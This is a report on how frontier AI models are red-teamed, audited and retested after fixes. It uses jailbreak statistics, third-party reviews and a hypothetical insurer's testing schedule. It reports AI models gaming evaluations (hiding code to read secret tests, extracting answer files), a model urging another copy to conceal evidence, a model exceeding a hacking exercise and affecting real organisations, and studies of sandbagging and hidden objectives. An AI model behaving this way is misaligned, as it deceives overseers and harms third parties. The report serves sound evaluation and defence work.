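Testing a jailbreak on single requests can give a very different result from testing it on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and the filters have a 1% chance of stopping the model at each one. The jailbreak will get through on 99% of single requests, but only about 13% of the long tasks will run to the end (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). This assumes that the steps are independent. If the attacker finds a description of the work that the filters never flag, all 200 steps will get through.

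The same arithmetic helps interpret OpenAI's figures for its monitors, which caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Missing nearly one in five cyber cases is serious if an attacker needs only one answer, but it matters less if the attack takes hundreds of steps and the monitors can end it at any of them.

Alongside the human testing, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100 processor-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. This figure is a better measure of the computing budget than of how long the testing lasted, since a thousand A100s would need about 29 days to do this and ten thousand would need about three.

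OpenAI then ran the best jailbreak from that search on CyberGym:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards as they were in the first tests | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so an attacker who got past the filters could have used nearly all of it. The original safeguards blocked about seven in eight of the tasks that the jailbroken model could otherwise solve, and the repairs blocked the rest.

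The last row gives the success rate of one attack, not of attacks on GPT-5.6 in general. OpenAI used this attack to decide what to strengthen and then tried it again, so even a narrow repair could have brought the figure to 0%. The success rate of the best jailbreak from a fresh search of the same size would measure the repairs better. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model and aims to make them hard to find. It says it dealt with everything the four organisations found before launch, though UK AISI, which tested separately, expected more red-teaming to turn up jailbreaks similar to its own.

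### Harder tests and larger budgets

A short evaluation usually has to rely on existing tests, which are becoming too easy for strong models. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's ability. If the model had failed nearly all of them, METR could have stopped there. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without building harder tasks.

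Somebody has to write each new task, check that it is possible, estimate how long a skilled person would need and look for shortcuts. This is slow work when the tasks take a person several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measuring such abilities was also becoming harder.

The insurer needs different tests. Its team could build a copy of the claims process and fill it with 500 old claims, including some known frauds, with the personal details changed. Investigators would first have to agree on the right decision for each claim. This might take two weeks, but the team could then measure how many fraudulent claims the assistant pays and how many honest ones it rejects.

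Developers can go further because they have records of how people use their products. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and had the new one rewrite the last reply. It used the results to forecast that the share of replies with prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. A tester would need about 200,000 conversations with each model to have a good chance of detecting such a small change. OpenAI checked the method by simulating the older model and comparing the results with what had actually happened, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.2. This method is good for estimating what ordinary users will run into, but it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new approach after the release.

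Elicitation also takes time, partly because a model may need a lot of computation to perform at its best. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack simulated networks, including a company network that took 32 steps to break into completely. When they raised the limit on what an agent could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could do the same by spending more money, without any special skill.

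A report of a failed attack should therefore state how many tokens and how much calendar time the tester used. "The agent did not get in" means little if the tester stopped at 10 million tokens and a criminal might pay for 100 million. Time matters because ten three-hour runs in parallel aren't equivalent to one 30-hour run, in which the agent can keep building on its earlier discoveries. GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour browser attack was a long run of this kind.

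OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that doesn't refuse, so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. It also provided the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools.

### When the score depends on the transcripts

Scores from long agent tasks can be far off unless someone reads what the agent did. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are an example. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

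The model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, and it calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
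|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Each of the three options has a drawback. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model for something other than the skill being tested. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

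METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion depends partly on numbers from the company under test. Closing the loopholes, clarifying the rules and rerunning the tasks would have given a better measurement. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the reruns would also have shown whether the cheating was a habit or partly a misunderstanding.

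METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the misbehaviour was, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much cheating and concealment, it would probably catch worse. This is much weaker evidence about models that hide misbehaviour well than about clumsy ones, and one of the incidents OpenAI reported involved a model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR also says that if later models appear to misbehave less, they may simply have learned to avoid detection. It says traditional testing before release can't settle whether this has happened, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

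Transcripts can also reveal harm that a table of successes and failures leaves out. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the internet connection deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. To avoid similar harm, the insurer's team should connect its test copy to fake bank accounts.

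Large collections of transcripts have to be searched with software, and a quick search can miss things. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three break-ins that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude models might have reached the internet by mistake. To disclose the break-ins quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked one set. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in that set (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

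Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search because it covered far more, though a Claude model may share blind spots with the Claude models whose work it reads. The fourth incident was discovered only because Anthropic had to assemble records for an outsider, an easily overlooked benefit of long reviews.

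### Checking the developer's own evidence

Attacking a system can't reveal many of the facts that determine how safe it is. For example, testers can't tell from a chat window whether anyone reads the system's alerts. A reviewer has to ask for documents, question the people who wrote them and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an internal review and passages that the public version left out, and it asked more than two dozen questions. METR's separate *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, though the conclusion could still be correct. Attacking the model, even for a long time, would probably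 not have revealed this gap in the argument.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into eight main claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. This structure lets a reviewer accept one claim and reject another.

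In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

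The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too, but the next model could be unsafe if this one is safe because it can't do much harm.

The October review also shows what non-public information can add. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the risk report, so it didn't take months of testing. Access to the right document can sometimes reveal more than extra weeks of review, although a document contains only what its authors knew and chose to write down.

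A reviewer should therefore check the controls directly where possible. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it made its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk less favourable as a result. The insurer could guard against a similar gap by running a few known attacks through its live filters every week and checking that an alert reaches a person. Its team should also find out whether former employees' logins still work, who can edit the assistant's instructions, and whether a model update can go live without the insurer's approval.

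### The same model, examined twice

METR has done both a shorter and a longer review of one version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In September 2026 it used ordinary access to the model, a questionnaire, an interview and some other information from Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

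METR considered the same version, along with several other models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They reviewed internal test results, computing use, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

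The longer assessment let METR answer a question about the company that no amount of access to a finished model would have settled, but the answer was still imprecise after 11 weeks. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other developers' models. METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could disclose the redactions publicly, but readers have to trust its interpretation of data they can't see.

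METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report with the same high access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but its more useful finding for deployers is that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### A laboratory trial

Some questions take weeks to answer because the process under study is slow. To learn whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology, for example, researchers have to wait for the beginners to learn and the cells to grow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models, on tasks that together modelled part of the work needed to produce a virus.

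In the trial, 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (about five). The difference was not significant, and the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

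The result looks quite different from UK AISI's finding that AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but both can be right, because a beginner may write a good plan with a model's help and then contaminate the samples. A two-day test can measure at most the quality of the written answer, and anyone who treated that as a measure of the danger would probably overestimate how much these models helped beginners in 2025.

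The trial also took long enough that developers had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It tested models from mid-2025, so its result isn't evidence that current models don't help.

Some of the insurer's questions also take weeks to answer. A false claim may look genuine on the day the assistant pays it, and the fraud may be discovered only when the same car appears in another claim a month later. An eight-week trial in which the assistant recommends payments and people make the decisions could catch some of these cases before the company pays.

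### Audits with a planted flaw

In most reviews, nobody knows how many weaknesses the testers missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training by exploiting their supposed biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model also learned not to reveal this when asked.

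Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

This is some of the most direct evidence on how access affects a review, and it suggests that a short review with deep access can beat a short review without it. But there were only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one with black-box access. The teams also differed in their members and methods, and they presumably suspected that there was something to find, which the insurer's testers can't assume.

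Later experiments gave more mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, into 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, particularly one that used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well when tested alone helped the agent little. The agent did not always use them or draw the right conclusions from their results. The training method also greatly affected how hard a behaviour was to find.

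In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform deliberately in tests, and another team could not reliably tell them apart from models that were actually weak. Black-box methods failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and methods that used the models' internals raised false alarms. Briefly training a model on correct answers worked better at bringing out hidden ability, but it could also improve an honest model, so an improvement didn't prove deception.

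Together, these experiments suggest that deeper access is valuable mainly to people who know how to use it. A company that buys white-box access for a team with no experience of model internals may get little for its money.

People often cite an account of GPT-4's testing as evidence of how much time a review needs. OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that testers had six months with it. One of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a test of a few weeks would have missed them. But this is one unnamed person's recollection, and the article doesn't establish whether the testers needed those two months or spent part of them waiting for better tools or a later version of the model.

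### Separating time from access and skill

No study seems to isolate the effect of time. In the hidden-objective audits, every team had three days, but their access varied. METR's two examinations of Mythos 5.2 differed in length, access and research question. OpenAI's outside testers had more than a month, but they also had years of experience with its models and could see details of the safeguards that attackers can't. When a long review finds more than a short one, the reason could be the extra time or any of these other differences.

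An experiment could separate the effects of review time and access to internals. Researchers would plant the same flaws in copies of a system and randomly assign teams to three days or three weeks, with or without access to internals. The teams would have similar experience and the same computing budget. Each of the four combinations would need several teams so that one strong tester could not decide the result. The experiment would be expensive, but much cheaper than continuing to choose review lengths mostly by guesswork.

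In the meantime, testers could record the date and hour of every finding, who made it and what access they had. After an eight-week review, the insurer could see what its team had found by the third day, by the second week and by the end. If every serious finding came in the first two weeks, it might book a shorter review next time. This comparison would slightly understate what a short test can find, because testers with eight weeks spend the first few days reading documents and setting up tools, while those with three days start attacking on the first morning.

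### Cost, dependence and new versions

An eight-week review by four people working full time would take 1,280 hours, compared with 40 for the insurer's five-day test with one tester. It would also take up the time of the insurer's engineers, fraud investigators and lawyers. That effort makes sense for automatic payments, where a weakness could cost money every day until somebody noticed, but it would be wasted on a change to the assistant's greeting.

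Long reviews can also make reviewers dependent on the company they examine, because deep access usually comes with conditions. As with GPT-5, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it to be a check for confidential information. But METR warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, though it made no redactions.

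These cases show no sign that a developer changed an unwelcome conclusion, but readers see only the reviews that were published. In its 11-week assessment, METR had the right to disclose that redactions took place. This right helps because a developer can't then remove evidence without the public knowing.

A reviewer can depend on the developer for information as well as permission. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 but based its conclusions primarily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background information about earlier models. It ran only a few tests itself. Using the developer's results saves a lot of work, and an outside team could hardly have run 212 benchmarks in that time. But the reviewer may repeat any mistakes the developer made in its tests. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to choose a few of the most important tests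 and rerun them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. That is a sensible minimum, but an unpaid evaluator who needs the company's permission to continue is still not fully independent. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also start to share its assumptions. The insurer could deal with this cheaply by adding, for the last two weeks, one tester who has never seen the system.

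The hardest problem for long reviews is that the system may change before they finish. METR's review of the February risk report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that came soon after.

One response is to review the company as well as the model, since a company's monitoring, security and decision-making usually change more slowly than its products. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a month-long pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR (2026) has since come to favour periodic reviews of companies over a separate review for each release.

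*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment inside the developer, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The assessment would start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. Continuous assessment avoids relying on a single report that is out of date by the time it is published, but it requires money and trained people all year. As of late 2026, developers have only begun to try it.

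## Retesting after fixes and updates

A test result applies to one version of a system with one set of settings. Developers also need to show that a fix works on the version customers use, and the next update may undo it. Performance can change substantially between versions with the same name. When the UK AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Claude Mythos Preview, it got stronger results in cyberattack tests than the checkpoint the institute had already reported on, and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

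### How to retest a repair

Suppose the insurer first tries to stop the invoice leak with a filter that looks for hidden instructions in uploaded documents. A retest has five parts and might take two days:

1. Confirm that the build under test is the one customers use, or will use.
2. Replay the original attack under the original settings.
3. Try variants, such as other wordings and other types of document. The tester should show the engineers only half of these and keep the rest back.
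4. Test neighbouring requests, meaning other harm that the same weakness might allow. Hidden text might make the assistant tell a customer to ring a fraudster's phone number, for example.
5. Measure new false refusals by running ordinary documents through the system before and after the repair.

The results might look like this:

| Test | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original invoice | 14 of 20 leaked | 0 of 20 |
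| Variants the engineers saw | 20 of 30 leaked | 0 of 30 |
| Variants the tester kept back | 19 of 30 leaked | 9 of 30 |
| Fake phone number | 12 of 40 worked | 11 of 40 |
| Ordinary documents wrongly blocked | 2 of 1,000 | 31 of 1,000 |

The rows other than the invoice replay show that the engineers fitted the filter to the examples they had, and that it does almost nothing about the fake phone number. An insurer that only replayed the invoice would wrongly think it had fixed the leak. If customers upload 500 documents a day, the filter also blocks about 15 legitimate ones daily, up from one.

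The number of replays should depend on how often the attack used to work. By the rule of three, an attack that worked one time in 20 needs about 60 replays with no successes. With only 20 replays, the attack would have a 36% chance of failing every time even without a fix.

False refusals deserve as much attention as the attacks, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every other part of the retest. In tests by SecureBio that OpenAI published, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on failed to refuse 17.1% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol. If a service received 1,000 harmless biology requests for every harmful one, and all of them resembled SecureBio's, switching from Sol to Astra would block about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful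 one it stopped. That may be a good trade for dangerous biology, but it would be a bad one for a filter meant to block advice on padding insurance claims.

### Checking which version answered

Testers can misidentify the build they are retesting in several ways. One is that a request may reach a different model from the one they chose. When Fable 5's newest classifier blocks a request, for example, the request goes to an older model. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. The same mistake could make the results of a retest look worse or better than they should.

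The tester's account can also affect the result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a setting in which the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Someone who has spent a week attacking Astra from one account may therefore be retesting it under a stricter setting than customers get. A fresh account, opened with the developer's permission, would avoid this.

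A simple way to check that the new filter is running is to agree on a harmless phrase that it always blocks. If the phrase gets through, the filter is off, and the tester can stop before wasting a day. Antivirus makers have long used a harmless test file in the same way. The tester should send the phrase through every route customers can use, since a filter may cover the website but not the phone app.

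### The GPT-5.5 repair that UK AISI could not check

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), experts at the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent.

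GPT-5.5 had serious cyberattack abilities that a jailbreak could unlock. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, The Decoder's summary of UK AISI's report, reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

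OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The obvious next step was for UK AISI to replay its jailbreak against the final configuration and, if that failed, spend some hours adapting it. But UK AISI could not validly retest the safeguards because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue in the version provided".

The Decoder places the problem in the "deployed version", which would be more worrying because customers may then have been using a model without the full repair. If only the testers' copy had the wrong settings, customers may have had the repaired safeguards all along. OpenAI's wording is probably more reliable here, since the company supplied the testers' copy, but neither account explains what the problem was.

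OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external red-teaming campaigns, which is some further evidence that they worked. But it doesn't say whether it replayed UK AISI's jailbreak, and blocking other attacks is only indirect evidence that the safeguards would block that one.

The finding is therefore well supported, but the evidence that the fix works is weak. A deployer reading the card in April could reasonably have assumed that a skilled team would still get through in about a day, and limited what it let the model do. Nothing suggests that the fix failed, but the people best placed to test it never got a fair chance. Sending them the final build a few days earlier, and checking the settings with a harmless phrase first, might have been enough to give them one.

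### GPT-5.6 and jailbreaks in every round

For GPT-5.6, released in July, UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI says UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They did not seem to make the model less capable on public hacking benchmarks.

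By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. This wording does not establish that the institute retested the fixes and failed to bypass them. UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

That expectation reflects the difference between fixing an instance, which stops one attack and perhaps its close copies, and fixing a class, which removes whatever made a whole family of attacks work. The insurer's document filter mostly fixed an instance. The rule that the assistant may email only the account holder would fix a class, but the assistant would still follow hidden text, so it might still read out the fake phone number. The report should therefore state which class the repair covers.

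Model developers rarely have a rule that simple, so they rely on training and classifiers, which learn from examples. One way to check whether a repair works beyond those examples is to record how long testers take to find a jailbreak in each round. If successive jailbreaks take 4, 5 and 4 hours, the repairs are fixing only the individual jailbreaks found. If they take 4, 20 and 60 hours, the repairs are making the next jailbreak much harder to find. OpenAI did not publish hours by round for GPT-5.6, so readers can't tell which pattern applies.

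Another way is to test against attacks that the developer kept out of training. OpenAI did this for Astra with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts overall. Even if all its failures were on prompts from the unfamiliar attacker, it refused at least 83% of those prompts. This is good evidence that the training did more than teach Astra to recognise particular attacks.

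The comparison with older models is less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the same cyber prompts and 5.8% of those in one biology category. But OpenAI had set the attacker models to beat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. A new model nearly always looks better than its predecessors when tested on prompts they failed.

### What the testers' access says about real attackers

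UK AISI had grey-box access to GPT-5.6, much like that of the private red-teaming organisations, and could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. The hours it spent finding a jailbreak are therefore an equally poor guide to how long a criminal would need to find the same one.

However, the access mainly helps people find a jailbreak, and someone who later learns of it could probably use it from an ordinary account. Attackers can also recover part of the information they lack by watching which messages get blocked, and UK AISI's own boundary point technique relies only on this. The jailbreaks are therefore strong evidence of real weaknesses, even though UK AISI had help finding them.

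When retesting, testers with grey-box access can find out why a fix works, then replay the attack from an ordinary account to check whether customers have the fix.

### Two models with the same name

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the versions by month.

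A company whose staff used both ChatGPT and Codex was now running two different models, both called GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had a July report that gave only the model's name, that report still applied to the model in Codex but no longer to the one in ChatGPT. Readers couldn't have learned this from the report, because it still accurately described the model the testers had examined.

UK AISI's July findings are a reasonable first guess about the August versions, since OpenAI says it gave them the same set of safeguards. But some of the classifiers in that set read a model's internal activity, and OpenAI trains and tunes those separately for each model, so the same design might work less well on a new version. Comparing the scores in the two cards wouldn't settle whether it does, because OpenAI warns that its graders and test sets change between cards.

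A model's scores can change substantially after an update, even if its name stays the same. On deliberately difficult requests for sexual content, the original GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable answers 83.6% of the time. That rate rose to 98.9% after an update in May and was 97.0% after another in June. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT for paying customers, scored 91.4%. OpenAI relies on an extra filter to compensate for the lower score.

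In simulated long conversations about self-harm, the score fell from 96.7% for the June version to 90.1% for the August Sol. OpenAI saw no matching rise in bad answers when it tried the new model with real users, and planned to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. A deployer that had tested only the June version would have missed both the drop and the difference between the tests.

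The surrounding product can change the result even when the model stays the same:

- OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in ChatGPT, Codex and one of its interfaces for software developers, but not in an older interface called Chat Completions. For some requests through the monitored interface, the system can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.
- Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A deployer that writes its own instructions shouldn't assume it will get the same improvement.
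- In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that never stops working gives attackers more openings than a chat window does.

The published evidence changes too. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got a list of corrections two days after launch, including one to the description of a set of safeguards. Anyone who relies on a system card should save a dated copy and check the change log before the next decision.

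The insurer's own reports should therefore name the product or interface as well as the version. If the developer lets customers stay on a dated version, the insurer can do that until it has tested the next one.

### Testing after release

OpenAI promised to run automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks as people reported them. For Astra, it describes four kinds of work:

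- It replayed known jailbreaks and found no material regressions, meaning old attacks that had started to work again.
- It tried systematic variations of those attacks, none of which produced a successful exploit on its benchmark.
- It searched for new methods and found more jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. It then added protections against them.
- It continues to test those protections after release and has a response team on duty around the clock.

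Only the search for new methods found new weaknesses, so a company that only replayed old attacks would have reported no weaknesses. Four private organisations also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Their result and OpenAI's are compatible because the organisations had less access than OpenAI's own team, which could read the model's chain of thought, and because the criteria required a jailbreak to leave the model able to do useful work.

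In its account of this testing, OpenAI doesn't say how often it repeats each part or what result would make it restrict the model. Deployers would benefit from knowing both. Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That finding is useful, but it dates from when Anthropic wrote the card, so deployers still need to run their own tests.

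### A schedule for both kinds of test

The insurer can combine cheap automated tests, short triage and occasional long reviews. The intervals below are rough guesses for a company like this one.

| Test | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Every night, and after every change | All saved attacks, a sample of ordinary documents, the harmless phrase that the filter should block, and some new variants each week |
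| Rapid triage | At each material change: a new model version, instructions, tool, filter, data source or group of users | One to five days on whatever changed, plus a retest of earlier repairs |
| Comprehensive review | Before the assistant gets a power that could do lasting harm, such as paying claims; when a new model is far more capable; otherwise every two years | The whole system, over several weeks |

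Some events shouldn't wait for the schedule:

| What happens | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| A saved attack works again | Reruns it 20 times, switches off the affected tool if the harm would be hard to undo, and starts triage |
| The model's answers to fixed prompts change without notice | Runs all the automated tests, then triage if the results have moved |
| Somebody publishes a new attack on the underlying model | Tests that attack on its own product within a day or two |
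| False refusals double | Starts triage of the filters |
| Two repairs of the same weakness fail | Starts a review of the cause |
| Triage finds a universal jailbreak, or a leak that monitoring missed | Limits the assistant and starts a review |
| Testers can't tell which safeguard stopped them | Gives them deeper access, and extends the test into a review if they still can't tell |

A review can cover only part of a system. If two repairs of the document filter fail, the insurer could spend two or three weeks reviewing how the assistant reads documents and leave account security for later.

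OpenAI's escalation before it released Astra was much larger. When it judged that the model might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks, it delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. A deployer can't run those tests itself, but it can treat the developer's announcement as a reason to recheck what its own product lets the model do.

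Automated tests will raise some false alarms. Suppose the nightly set contains 200 attacks, and each still has a one in 1,000 chance of working. At least one will succeed on about 18% of nights (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), or more than once a week. Staff who get that many alarms will soon ignore them, so the software should rerun a successful attack before alerting anyone. If the attack exposes customers' records, the software should switch off the tool before rerunning the attack.

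The nightly set also becomes a weaker test over time because it contains only known attacks, so each triage and review should add new ones. The developer of a hosted model may see the attacks in its logs and block those exact wordings, so the tester should keep some in reserve for the next triage.

Most of this retesting takes little time. Triaging six material changes a year, with one tester spending two days on each, would take 96 hours, compared with 1,280 for the eight-week review. The insurer can then test every material change without guessing which ones are harmless.
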